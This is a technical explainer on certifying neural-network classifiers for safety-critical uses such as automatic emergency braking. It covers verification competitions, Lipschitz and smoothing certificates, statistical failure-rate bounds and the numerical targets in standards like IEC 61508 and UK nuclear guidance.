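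A property of a network with only five inputs can cover a whole region of flight situations, but an image has thousands of inputs, and verifiers are mostly limited to small neighbourhoods of individual images. One part of the competition uses two CIFAR-100 networks, with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, and leaves out the images that a simple bound can already handle. The winning tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, proved 127 of 200 images robust, found counterexamples for 33, and ran out of time on 40. The transformers in the competition, which use the architecture behind most current language models, have two or three layers, about 70,000 parameters and an accuracy of around 60%, and the perturbation radius is a single brightness step. The competition also includes an object detector of the YOLO family, but its internal network is much smaller than the original's, and its images are 52 × 52 pixels,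 while SMIRK's camera delivers more than 130 times as many pixels.

In the main track, alpha-beta-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases (94%). The participants voted on which problems to include, and the proposers chose the networks and often filtered the images, so this figure doesn't measure the share of real images a verifier could handle.

On six networks trained to be verifiable, alpha-beta-CROWN timed out on 5% of 60,000 cases with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The timeout rate was highest, at 14.3%, for a wide CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. That network's certified accuracy was 60.3%, compared with 66.0% for a narrower one. But if every undecided image were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the narrow one 72.6%, so the time limit may have determined which network ranked higher.

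### Networks with limited sensitivity

A designer can build a network whose sensitivity has a known limit, instead of analysing a finished one. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change, so if the image moves by a distance r, the scores move by at most L × r. Once L is known, computing a certificate takes one ordinary run of the network. If the top score exceeds the runner-up by M, no ℓ2 alteration smaller than M/(√2 × L) can change the answer.

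The tiny network has only one score, so its certified radius is t/L. Multiplying the most that each layer can stretch distances gives an upper bound on L. The first layer stretches them by a factor of √2, ReLU never stretches them, and the last layer stretches them by at most √2, so L is at most 2. The radius is therefore 0.35/2 = 0.175, which is exact because lowering b by 0.175 brings t to zero.

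In ordinary networks, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually so large that the certified radius is close to zero. Brau and colleagues describe several ways of keeping L at 1, most of which restrict each layer to rotations, reflections and other operations that don't increase the distance between inputs. Training must also produce large margins. On one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network was certified robust on the same image up to a distance of 0.24.

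In 2019, Cohen and colleagues described smoothing as the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet images. Since then, Lipschitz-bounded networks have reached ImageNet too, and one recent design has scaled to billions of parameters. Standard attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of other image networks. Smoothing is related to these methods because it also bounds a Lipschitz constant. If s is the smoothed probability of a label, then Φ⁻¹(s) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the underlying network.

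### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

All these guarantees are theorems about exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two programs that run the same network but add in a different order can therefore classify an image close to the decision boundary differently.

Rounding has caused trouble even for the referees at VNN-COMP. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the rules slightly, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the altered input has to meet the specification exactly. If the output misses by less than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its counterexample no longer overturns another tool's proof. The organisers also specified which software version is used for checking.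 Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference program rounds as well. A car maker has the same problem if the car's chip calculates slightly differently from the computer that ran the verifier. Some tools account for rounding. PyRAT, which came third, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Verifiers also have ordinary software bugs. At VNN-COMP 2026, eight of 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or claimed a counterexample they did not supply. Their totals ranged from one for the winner to 955 for an unfinished newcomer with a bug in its output. Vibecheck came second without a recorded error, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding tool. But a clean record is limited evidence of correctness, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems in advance, and a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a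 valid counterexample. To help catch false proofs, the alpha-beta-CROWN team contributed a set of problems with hidden counterexamples. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

Certificates from a network's Lipschitz constant are just as vulnerable. Brau and colleagues report that researchers who formally verified a certifier of this type found exploitable faults in an earlier, widely cited implementation. In one demonstration, that implementation certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, even though attacks within that radius succeeded at a still higher rate. A common source of error is the standard method for estimating how far a layer can stretch distances. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an L that is too small. If the estimate for the tiny network were 1.8 instead of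 2, the certified radius would be 0.194, and an attacker could change the answer well inside it.

α does not account for any of this. A 99.9% confidence level accounts for bad luck in the sampling, but assumes that the noise is Gaussian, the formula is correct and the program works as intended. When α is one in a billion, the chance of a programming mistake is almost certainly greater than α.

### Proving the wrong thing

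A proof about a network can be correct without guaranteeing that the network stays accurate under attack. In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) tested networks that use brain signals recorded from the scalp to identify which of four movements a person is imagining. For EEGNet, a small network with 2,484 parameters, Bindra multiplied the layer limits to get L and then checked that an alteration of size ε never moved the output by more than L × ε. The check passed for all nine subjects at every ε, but attacks at ε = 0.25 cut accuracy by 25.7 percentage points, from 59.4% to about 34%, where guessing would give 25%.

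The title overstates what the experiment shows. If L is a valid limit, the output can't move by more than L × ε, so the check was bound to pass and its passing carried no information. Certifying an input requires the permitted movement to be smaller than the margin between the top two scores. Bindra ran that test as well, and it certified no inputs at any ε above zero, so the attacks didn't break any genuine certificates. The study is still a useful warning for readers of safety reports, because "the Lipschitz check passed at every attack strength" would be true of a decoder that an attacker can reduce to little better than guessing.

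Even a valid certificate shows only that the classifier's answer is stable around the input. Brau and colleagues point out that a confidently wrong model will remain confidently wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. Researchers can compare the certified answer with the correct label on a benchmark, but a vehicle on the road has no label to check against. Its braking system may miss a pedestrian and return "no pedestrian" with a valid certificate.

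### Beyond the radius

A certificate also gives no guarantee for images outside its radius, including some that a driver would consider identical to the original. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat stands in front of a light wall and moves sideways by one pixel. Along one edge of the coat, 100 pixels high, three colour values per pixel change from 0.2 to 0.8. The change along that edge alone is an ℓ2 distance of 10.4, about eleven times the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify at σ = 0.25. The next camera image therefore needs its own certificate, as does an image of any other pedestrian.

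Developers can choose a threat model that is closer to physical events. In one set of problems at VNN-COMP, the networks have to keep recognising an object while the camera shifts or turns. The shifts are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

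## How is a failure rate bounded for inputs no one has tested?

A certificate covers one image and its altered versions, but a braking system will process millions of untested images. To estimate how often it will fail on them, a developer has to test a sample and generalize to the rest. For ordinary driving, the developer can do this with the formula for failure-free tests. For a robustness claim, the developer also has to decide how altered versions count towards the failure rate, because every image has an enormous number of them.

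### Random and worst-case alterations

The worst-case failure rate is the share of images for which any alteration within the radius changes the classifier's answer. The random failure rate is the probability that a random alteration within the radius changes the answer, averaged over all images. Suppose one classifier is wrong for one in a thousand alterations of every image, and another is wrong for all alterations of one image in a thousand. Both have a random failure rate of 0.1%, but the worst-case failure rate is 100% for the first and 0.1% for the second.

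With many pixels, the two conventions can give very different results for a single image. If the classifier that adds up 361,000 weighted pixels is used again, now with weights of equal size, an attacker who uses the full radius can move the total by about 1,040 times the standard deviation produced by random changes within that radius. If an image lies ten of those standard deviations from the decision boundary, random changes would push it across less than once in 10^23 draws, while an attacker could do it with 1% of the radius.

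Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, compare six definitions of robustness, some worst-case and some random, and find none satisfactory. Nobody can check the worst case exhaustively. The random definitions usually set a tolerance, such as "at most 1% of an image's alterations may fail", and then estimate how many images meet it and with what confidence, which produces a probability of a probability of a probability. Mu and Lim prefer a single average over images and alterations, backed by a hypothesis test. This average is easier to interpret, but it is the same 0.1% for both classifiers in the example above.

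### A hypothesis test under attack

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PROSAC*, attack a calibration set of images that were not used in training and that come from the distribution the claim is about. They then test the hypothesis that the attack would succeed on more than a tolerated share of all images from that distribution. Their experiments use a tolerated share of 10%, a confidence level of 95%, and a calibration set of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. By their formula, a classifier passes if the attack changes its answer from right to wrong on at most 80 of them.

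An attack has settings, such as the number of steps and the step size, and an attacker will use whichever work best. The procedure calculates a p-value for each setting (roughly, the probability of seeing so few successes if the true share were 10%) and keeps the largest. No union bound is needed, because if even one setting succeeds too often in the population, the classifier can pass only through a lucky sample for that setting, which happens at most 5% of the time. Attacking 1,000 images with every setting is slow, so a search algorithm decides which ones to try. In a check with 100 combinations of settings, the search found a more cautious p-value than testing all 100 did.

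The paper's title refers to "provably safe certification", but the proof covers only the sampling of images. Feng and colleagues ran four published attacks, two with access to the network's internals and two without. Their guarantee applies to one named attack at a time, so the 95% does not apply to a better attack invented later. The definition of risk is also lenient because it counts only images that the classifier gets right before the attack, so a classifier that got every image wrong would have a risk of zero and pass.

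Even so, a 10% limit is hard to meet. The leading ImageNet network in Bunzel's collection loses about 17 percentage points of accuracy under AutoAttack, so its risk by this definition is about 17% and it would almost certainly fail.

### One sample for many promises

PROSAC tests a claim that the developer fixed beforehand. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri et al., 2025) lets the developer choose the claim after seeing the data. The method plots each sampled image as a point in a plane, using its model score and the distance to its nearest adversarial example as coordinates. A claim such as "inputs with a score of at least 0.9 are robust to a radius of 0.02" fails for points in the corner of that plane where the score is at least 0.9 and the distance is below 0.02.

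A theorem from learning theory gives a sample size large enough that, with high probability, every such corner holding more than a chosen share of the population contains at least one sampled point. If a corner then contains no sampled points, the inputs that would break the promise must make up no more than that share. The sample size depends on the chosen share, the confidence level and how geometrically simple the corners are. It doesn't depend on the number of pixels or categories, or on the network, because the method uses only the two numbers.

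For a share of 1 in 10,000 and an overall confidence level of 99%, the theorem requires 989,534 images. That is about 19 times the roughly 53,000 failure-free tests needed for a single promise fixed in advance, because the developer is free to choose the promise afterwards. The resulting guarantee is also weaker than 1 in 10,000. A promise about high-scoring inputs should hold for most of them, and they may be a small part of the population, so Blohm and colleagues divide the share by the smallest fraction of inputs that must reach the score, which they set at 1%. After nearly a million images, the developer can therefore say that fewer than 1 in 100 inputs with the stated score break the promise.

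The tool that measures the distances determines whether the guarantee is worst-case. For most runs, Blohm and colleagues used PGD, an attack that takes many small steps towards a wrong answer. It reports the nearest adversarial example it finds, but a nearer one may exist, so it can overstate the distance. They also used auto_LiRPA, which pushes bounds through the network and never overstates the distance. Because it is slower, they relaxed the target to 31,635 images and 1 in 20 high-scoring inputs. Neither tool checks whether the original answer was right.

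Blohm and colleagues ran the procedure 230 times on 40 networks, the largest with about 9.5 million parameters, and compared each guarantee with 10,000 test images. The test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 runs. Fourteen of the 19 exceptions came from two combinations of network and training, and they suspect that unrepresentative data caused most of these. Without those two combinations, 5 of 180 runs (2.8%) were exceptions, while the theorem allows 1%.

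The agreement is closer than the sampling method gave reason to expect. The theorem assumes independent images from the true distribution, but a million unused CIFAR-10 images were not available, so the experiment added noise to the 10,000 held back from training. Each image therefore appeared about 99 times, and the samples were not independent.

Blohm and colleagues also calculate how the bound changes if the sample comes from a slightly wrong distribution. Let Λ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the sampled and true distributions give to any event. The bound on the rate of broken guarantees rises from 0.0001/0.01, or 1%, to (0.0001 + Λ)/(0.01 − Λ), which is 12% when Λ is 0.001. When Λ reaches 0.01 there is no bound left, and no car maker knows the distribution of road scenes even that precisely.

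### Cheap checks with an average guarantee

Randomized smoothing is usually too slow to run on every camera image. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the smoothing certificate with a faster proxy that adds noise to the image once, runs the network once and approves the answer if the model score is above a threshold. They set the threshold by running the full certificate, with 2,000 noisy copies per image, on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. Images that the full certificate rejects may be fragile, so the threshold must be high enough that the proxy seldom approves them.

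The guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of future images will be approved even though an attacker has changed the answer. It holds for the worst alteration within an ℓ2 radius r, even if the attacker knows the whole network, provided they don't know the noise that the proxy is about to add.

The method works because the noise limits how much an alteration can change the proxy's approval rate, by the same formula that certifies a score. The developer therefore calibrates to a stricter rate than 5%, Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). With σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14, 0.41% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. The method also adds one imaginary false approval to the count, so 500 calibration images can't support any rate below 1 in 501, or 0.2%. That rules out a radius of 0.75, and Zargarbashi and colleagues report no result there for the standard version. A rate of one in a billion would require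 at least a billion calibration images.

| ImageNet, ResNet-50, σ = 0.5 | Full certificate approves | Proxy approves | False approvals by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.11% | 2.29% |
| Radius 0.25 | 64.91% | 46.29% | 1.25% |
| Radius 0.5 | 54.65% | 29.01% | 0.26% |

The proxy check takes one run of the network, compared with 1,950 for the full certificate. The system still needs 50 noisy copies to choose the answer, so the total falls from 2,000 runs to 51. If the system uses the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image, it approves 72.35% of images at radius 0.14, but the average rises to 829 runs.

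Statisticians call such a guarantee marginal because it averages over future images, noise, and the calibration set. It has no separate confidence level, so an unlucky calibration set can produce a rate above 5%, and one transformer averaged 5.79% on unaltered images. The rate can also be higher for a rare category. A proxy for a car could stay below 5% overall and do much worse on wheelchair users. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method where a bounded error is tolerable, for instance when auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs should get the full certificate.

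### A normal curve fitted to random noise

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) aims for the kind of failure probability that aircraft engineers use for jet engines. It covers accidental disturbances, such as scratches on a lens, and explicitly excludes malicious attacks. Random alterations rarely change the classifier's answer, so counting failures directly would take too many samples. *RoMA* instead estimates how close altered inputs come to causing a failure.

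For one image, the tool generates about 1,000 random alterations within an ℓ∞ radius, typically 0.04, or ten brightness steps. For each alteration, it records the runner-up score, which is the highest score the network gives to any wrong label. It then fits a normal curve to these scores and uses the curve to calculate the probability that the runner-up score exceeds a threshold, typically 0.6. In one example, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059, so about 4% of the curve was above the threshold. A wrong answer with a score below 0.6 doesn't count as a failure, because Levy and Katz expect the system to warn its operator when that happens.

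The scores formed a normal curve for fewer than 13% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For the others, the tool applies the Box–Cox transformation, which raises every score to a power chosen to make the distribution look normal, and tests again. If the transformed scores also fail, the tool gives no estimate, which happened for about 10% of the images in one experiment and 18% in another. The averages therefore leave out the images with the most irregular scores. Among the remaining images, random alterations caused failures 2.9% of the time for cats and 0.6% for trucks.

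*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends RoMA from single images to whole categories. It took 100 images from each CIFAR-10 category, ran RoMA on those the network classified correctly, and averaged the results. In this version, a failure is a change of more than 0.07 in the score for the correct label. Average robustness ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes, although the airplane images all showed one model, the Airbus A320-200.

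The tool uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the average. If n independent values lie in a range of width w, the chance that their average exceeds the true mean by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²/w²). Robustness scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so w is 1. For 100 images and a margin of 5 percentage points, the limit on that chance is 61%, which is nearly useless. The tool instead sets w to ten standard deviations of the observed scores and reports a limit below 0.16% for the worst category. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't permit that substitution, because 100 observed scores can't rule out a rare image with a score near zero. Even with the substitution, an average score of 99.91% with a margin of 5 points is compatible with a failure rate of 5%.

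### The check against exact counts

In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the input space into ever smaller regions until it can compute the exact share of inputs that violate a property. Exact Count finished within 24 hours on six small networks.

| True failure rate | RoMA's estimate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% | −0.96 |
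| 20.88% | 20.76% | −0.12 |
| 50.33% | 50.48% | +0.15 |
| 55.44% | 54.44% | −1.00 |
| 68.20% | 67.94% | −0.26 |
| 95.35% | 95.41% | +0.06 |

RoMA also produced estimates for five ACAS Xu networks in under 16 minutes each, but Exact Count timed out on these, so there is nothing to compare them with.

An error of at most one percentage point is good for failure rates this high, though a tester could do as well by counting failures among 10,000 random alterations, where the standard error is half a point or less. An error of one point can't support a claim of one failure in a billion, which is a rate ten million times smaller. RoMA also underestimated the failure rate in four of the six cases, which makes a classifier look safer than it is.

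Checks on failure rates above 10% cannot validate the far tail of the curve. A normal distribution reaches one in a billion about six standard deviations above its mean, but the highest of 1,000 sampled scores will typically lie only a little over three above it, so the rest of the curve is extrapolated. Suppose one alteration in a million falls in a small region where the network is badly wrong. A sample of 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of missing that region, and the scores can then pass the test for normality and give an estimate of one in a billion, which is a thousand times too low.

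Engineers meet this problem at much less extreme probabilities. In *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator*, a 2026 study of slope failures, a curve fitted to an ordinary sample put the probability of collapse at 0.24%, while simulation aimed at the failures gave 0.091%, or about one in a thousand. The curve overestimated the probability by a factor of 2.7, which is an error on the safe side, but a fitted curve could also underestimate it.

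### One in a billion at 99%

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose RoMA and gRoMA as the basis for certifying AI systems once a regulator has set a target failure rate. Their example is an automatic emergency brake with a target of one failure in a billion hours. They note that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate in advance how many samples a target of one in a billion needs at 99% confidence, but they don't give that sample size or report measurements from an actual brake.

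Even if no sample fails, the margin t must be no larger than the target q, so n must be at least ln(1/α)/(2q²). The failure-free formula has q in the denominator instead of 2q².

| Target q | Failure-free tests at 99% | Hoeffding at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 460 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 2.3 × 10^12 |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 × 10^9 | 2.3 × 10^18 |

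At a million images per second, the 4.6 × 10^9 tests required by the failure-free formula take 77 minutes, while the 2.3 × 10^18 required by Hoeffding's bound take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bound is conservative. Its simple form ignores the fact that an average close to zero varies much less than an average close to one half. Feng and colleagues use a sharper form in PROSAC that takes this into account. When there are no failures, it reduces to (1 − q)^n, the same as the failure-free formula, so the extra factor of 500 million is avoidable.

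That would still require collecting 4.6 billion independent images, and the units wouldn't match. RoMA estimates a probability per random alteration, while the target is per hour, and a camera like SMIRK's takes 36,000 images in an hour. Levy and Perl also list two more fundamental limits. The scores may not become normally distributed, and random sampling may miss a narrow region where the network fails catastrophically, so that the procedure would certify an unsafe system.

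### Simulating rare failures

Statisticians have better ways to estimate small probabilities than fitting a curve. The baseline is plain Monte Carlo, which draws random inputs and counts failures. *SCARCE* (2026) reports that this method needs about ten million runs to estimate a probability of 1 in 100,000 to within 10%. Estimating a probability of 1 in a billion with the same precision takes about 100 billion runs.

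**Importance sampling** draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common and corrects for this by weighting each result. The weight is the input's probability under the true distribution divided by its probability under the sampling distribution. Suppose a failure occurs when a standard normal variable exceeds 6, which has a probability of about one in a billion. If the tester draws from a normal distribution centred on 6 instead, half of the draws are failures, each with a tiny weight, and about 700 draws estimate this probability to within 10%. In the study of slopes, 300 samples placed a probability of about 0.09% between 0.065% and 0.12%, while the same number of plain samples would probably have produced no failures.

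The tester has to know where the failures are. Suppose the system in the example also fails below −5, which the tester overlooks. The true failure probability is then about 290 times higher, but draws centred on 6 will practically never fall below −5. The estimate stays at one in a billion, and nothing in the data looks wrong. If a draw did land there, its weight would be so large that it would dominate the estimate. Levy and Katz cite this sensitivity to a few heavily weighted samples as a reason not to use the method. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) adds that even when the sampling distribution covers the failures, the estimate can have infinite variance unless the tester restricts that distribution.

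*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) keeps drawing some inputs from the original distribution. This keeps the weights bounded, which makes it possible to give a failure bound with a stated confidence level. If a tenth of the draws come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed ten. But importance sampling saves draws only when the tester knows where to look for failures. A failure region that the tester hasn't thought of receives only a tenth as many draws as it would in ordinary testing, so ruling it out takes ten times as many draws in total.

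**Multilevel splitting** estimates a small failure rate without the tester having to know where the failures are. It needs a number that measures how close an input is to failing, such as the highest wrong label's score minus the right label's score. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applied it to random alterations of images. The tester draws, say, 1,000 alterations and keeps the 100 closest to failing. The tester then copies these to make 1,000 new alterations and moves each copy in small random steps, never letting one get further from failure than the cutoff for the 100 that were kept. Nine rounds in which a tenth survive correspond to a probability of 0.1^9, or one in a billion, after 9,000 alterations plus the random steps between rounds.

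The product is right only if the surviving samples represent everything above each level. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes the assumption that each round depends only on the one before. In practice, the random steps also have to reach every part of the space above the current level. The method can miss a pocket of failures if the inputs around it look perfectly safe, because the rising levels then don't lead toward it. Someone also has to supply a measure of how close each input is to failure. *SCARCE* tries to learn this measure from data because some failures, such as a language model complying with a harmful request, have no obvious one. Its estimate for language models also requires an assumption about what share of users are attackers.

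Splitting and importance sampling both require a known input distribution. The tester defines the noise added to a given image, so its distribution is known. Nobody can write down the distribution of pedestrians, coats and weather, so the images still have to come from the road. A developer might use splitting to show, for each of 100 road images, that random noise changes the classifier's answer less than once in 10^12 draws. Even then, the developer could say with 99% confidence only that at most 4.5% of all other road images lack that property.

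## What numerical thresholds do established safety standards set?

Whether a bound of 4.5%, or even 1 in 1,000, is good enough depends on the consequences of failure. Engineers set such targets long before safety systems used neural networks. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes guidance on the computers that protect reactors. Aircraft makers must meet airworthiness rules for the whole aircraft and usually follow DO-178C, an industry standard, for its software. American defence programmes use MIL-STD-882E.

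| Rules | Strictest failure probability | Confidence level for showing it |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | 1 in 100,000 per demand, or 1 in a billion per hour | 95% or 99%, in a non-binding annex |
| UK nuclear guidance | 1 in 10,000 per demand | 95% to 99% |
| Civil aviation | 1 in a billion per flight hour, for each catastrophic failure condition | None |
| ISO 26262 | 1 in 100 million per hour, for random hardware failures | 70%, for parts proven in use |
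| MIL-STD-882E | Below 1 in a million over an item's life | None |

The figures in the middle column are hard to compare at a glance because their units differ. If a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year, a system at the nuclear limit, which fails in 1 of 10,000 shutdowns, fails about once in 88 million hours. That rate is only about eleven times the aviation limit, though the nuclear figure in the table is 100,000 times higher.

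### The four levels of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 sets targets for safety functions, which are protective tasks such as opening a relief valve when a vessel overheats. A safety function includes the sensors, software and moving parts that carry it out. Each function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Its failure limit is set per demand if it rarely has to act, and per hour if it acts often or continuously. The ranges below appear in the chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the failure-free histories from Annex D of the standard.

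| SIL | Failures per demand | Demands without failure (95% / 99%) | Failures per hour | Hours without failure (95% / 99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 300 / 460 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 3 million / 4.6 million |
| 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 3,000 / 4,600 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 30 million / 46 million |
| 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 30,000 / 46,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 300 million / 460 million |
| 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 300,000 / 460,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 3 billion / 4.6 billion |

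(Daniels and Tudor's copy has 460,000 hours for SIL 1 at 99%, evidently a misprint for 4.6 million.)

The limits per hour are roughly the limits per demand divided by 10,000, because "low demand" means at most once a year and a year has 8,760 hours. An automatic brake would need both kinds of limit, because it can fail on demand by missing a pedestrian and can also brake for a false detection, or "ghost", in any hour of driving.

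A system may fail less often than the lower end of its range. At SIL 4, though, a developer can't claim a probability of failure below the lower limit of 1 in 100,000 per demand, however many tests the system passes.

None of these figures is an explicit requirement for software. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) points out that they apply to complete safety functions and concern random failures, such as a component wearing out. IEC 61508 classes software failures as systematic, because a program that fails on an input will fail on it every time, and recommends development methods for software instead of setting numerical targets. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) argue in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that a numerical target still applies to the software, because the safety function can't reach its required level unless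 the software is reliable enough. They know of very few cases in which a developer has adequately demonstrated to an assessor that software meets such a target.

The standard's definition of failure on demand also fits classifiers poorly, because it measures average unavailability, roughly the share of time the system cannot act. The chapter on the standard's terms argues that this differs from q. A program that is always running and always wrong would score zero, because it is never unavailable. That reading may be too literal, because a note in the standard also counts failures caused by the demand itself, which could include wrong answers. But an engineer who calculates the figure only from breakdowns and repair times will omit misclassification.

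The current edition is the second, which IEC (2010) published on 30 April 2010. The final vote on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. IEC (2026) lists new wording, explanations and examples for Annex D among the changes. The new edition also clarifies its scope regarding artificial intelligence but adds little on attackers. IEC explains that the series contains no binding requirements on malicious action apart from those in the hazard and risk analysis.

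### What Annex D assumes

Annex D covers existing software with a record of use. It applies the formula for failure-free tests and sets the target at the strict end of each range. Ladkin and Littlewood use the lax end in their own tables, so every failure-free history in them is one-tenth as long. "SIL 3 at 99% confidence" can therefore mean 46,000 demands without a failure or 4,600, depending on which table a developer uses.

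Bishop and Povyakalo list the standard's assumptions for systems that act on demand:

1. The test inputs have the same distribution as the inputs in operation.
2. The test runs are independent of each other with respect to the cause of a failure.
3. An adequate mechanism detects any failures.
4. There are more than 100 tests.
5. No test fails.

The first assumption is the hardest for a learned classifier to meet. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions be identical, and give an example in which "very similar" isn't enough. Some software has a maintenance mode that disables the safety function and is switched on by a particular combination of inputs. The operating records don't include that combination, because nobody counts maintenance as normal use. A new customer whose equipment occasionally produces it will see failures that don't appear in the records, even though the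 inputs match in every other respect. A pedestrian classifier tested only by day has the same problem when it is used at night.

exida's *Effects of Non‐Uniform Software Input Sampling on Confidence Levels* goes further and concludes that a tester must show that the inputs were uniformly distributed, meaning that every possible input was equally likely. But Ladkin's urn argument works for any distribution, and for a camera the uniform requirement would be absurd. If every combination of pixel values is equally likely, practically every test image is static.

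A classifier can meet the second assumption better than ordinary software can. Daniels and Tudor object to the formula because most programs keep information from one run to the next. Their example is a program with a counter that works 65,535 times and then overflows, giving a wrong answer on the next run. By the formula, 65,535 successes support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 14,000, at 99% confidence. That claim is true over the long run, because the program fails once in every 65,536 runs, but the very next run is certain to fail. A trained classifier that handles each image separately avoids this problem because its answer doesn't depend on earlier images. The problem returns if the system tracks pedestrians from one image to the next. Even without tracking, images from one drive are too similar to count as independent tests.

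The third assumption is hard to meet on the road, because someone has to establish what was actually in front of the car. It is even harder to meet for a claim about adversarial robustness.

Many classifiers cannot meet the last assumption if the tester counts single images. SMIRK's requirements allow it to miss up to 7% of nearby pedestrians. At that rate, its chance of processing 100 independent images without a miss is less than one in a thousand. The developer therefore has to count whole encounters, which take much longer to collect. Retraining also invalidates the record, because the claim holds only for the version that passed, on the same hardware.

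### "Plugging in the numbers"

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper partly because assessors had told Ladkin of developers who wanted to look up their operating hours in Annex D's table and declare their software fit for SIL 2, 3 or 4. In their main example, a client wants to run a SIL 3 function on an existing operating system and has logs of about 100 million hours without a relevant failure. Ladkin and Littlewood's table requires 46 million hours for 99% confidence, but Annex D's requires 460 million. Whether the logs are sufficient therefore depends on which table is used, even before anyone checks the assumptions.

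A more serious problem is defining a single trial. An operating system retains state from one moment to the next, so its hours of operation aren't separate trials. The only plausible trial is a complete run from start-up to shutdown, and its input is everything the computer received during that run, including the order and timing. The same sequence is unlikely ever to occur twice. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the figures would hold only if exactly the same sequences recurred, and they don't see how anyone could demonstrate that.

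Taken literally, this requirement is stricter than is mathematically necessary. Test inputs don't have to include every input the system will later receive, as long as both come from the same distribution. This holds even for camera images, which never repeat exactly. But the practical objection still holds, because the client has to show that the new user's inputs come from the same distribution as the old users' inputs, and can't do so with a log of 100 million hours.

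Unknown influences can also invalidate a record. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had tried to avoid any dependence on satellite navigation and assured the assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

A year later, in his talk *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin (2016) called the annex's recommendation of the method for operating systems "woefully misleading". But he didn't want engineers to ignore operating experience. He asked the audience to imagine riding in either of two mine lifts with software-controlled safety systems. In the first, the software has worked for fifteen years. In the second, engineers have replaced equally reliable software because its paperwork didn't satisfy IEC 61508, and the new, perfectly documented version is making its first trip.

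### Reactor protection at Sizewell B

The formula suits reactor protection unusually well. At Sizewell B, the computerised protection system had to shut down the reactor when instruments indicated an emergency. Its claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 demands was based on 5,000 simulated demands. At the 99% confidence level that ONR recommends, 4,600 demands without a failure are enough to support that claim. A single failure would have invalidated it, because the required number would have risen to about 6,600.

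Bishop and Povyakalo explain why Annex D's assumptions are realistic for a reactor's shutdown system. Engineers can list the events that call for a shutdown, such as a loss of coolant or a pump failure, estimate how often each occurs, and simulate how temperature, pressure and neutron flux would change. The system resets after every shutdown, so one test doesn't affect the next, and a failure to shut down is easy to spot. Real emergencies would be far too rare to test with, since Ladkin expects less than one such shutdown a year, and 5,000 of them would take more than 5,000 years at a single reactor.

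ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) gives 1 failure in 10,000 demands as the best claim that current techniques can justify for a single computer-based safety system. Demonstrating this at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 failure-free tests. The claim is ten times less strict than the strictest in IEC 61508, yet ONR expects the developer to use SIL 4 methods to support it.

The guidance separates the target from the confidence level more clearly than most. Safety claims normally need a "high confidence" figure, which has a confidence level of 95% to 99%. In a risk model of the whole plant, engineers may use a "best estimate" at 50%. A target of 1 in 10,000 takes about 7,000 tests at 50% confidence and 46,000 at 99%.

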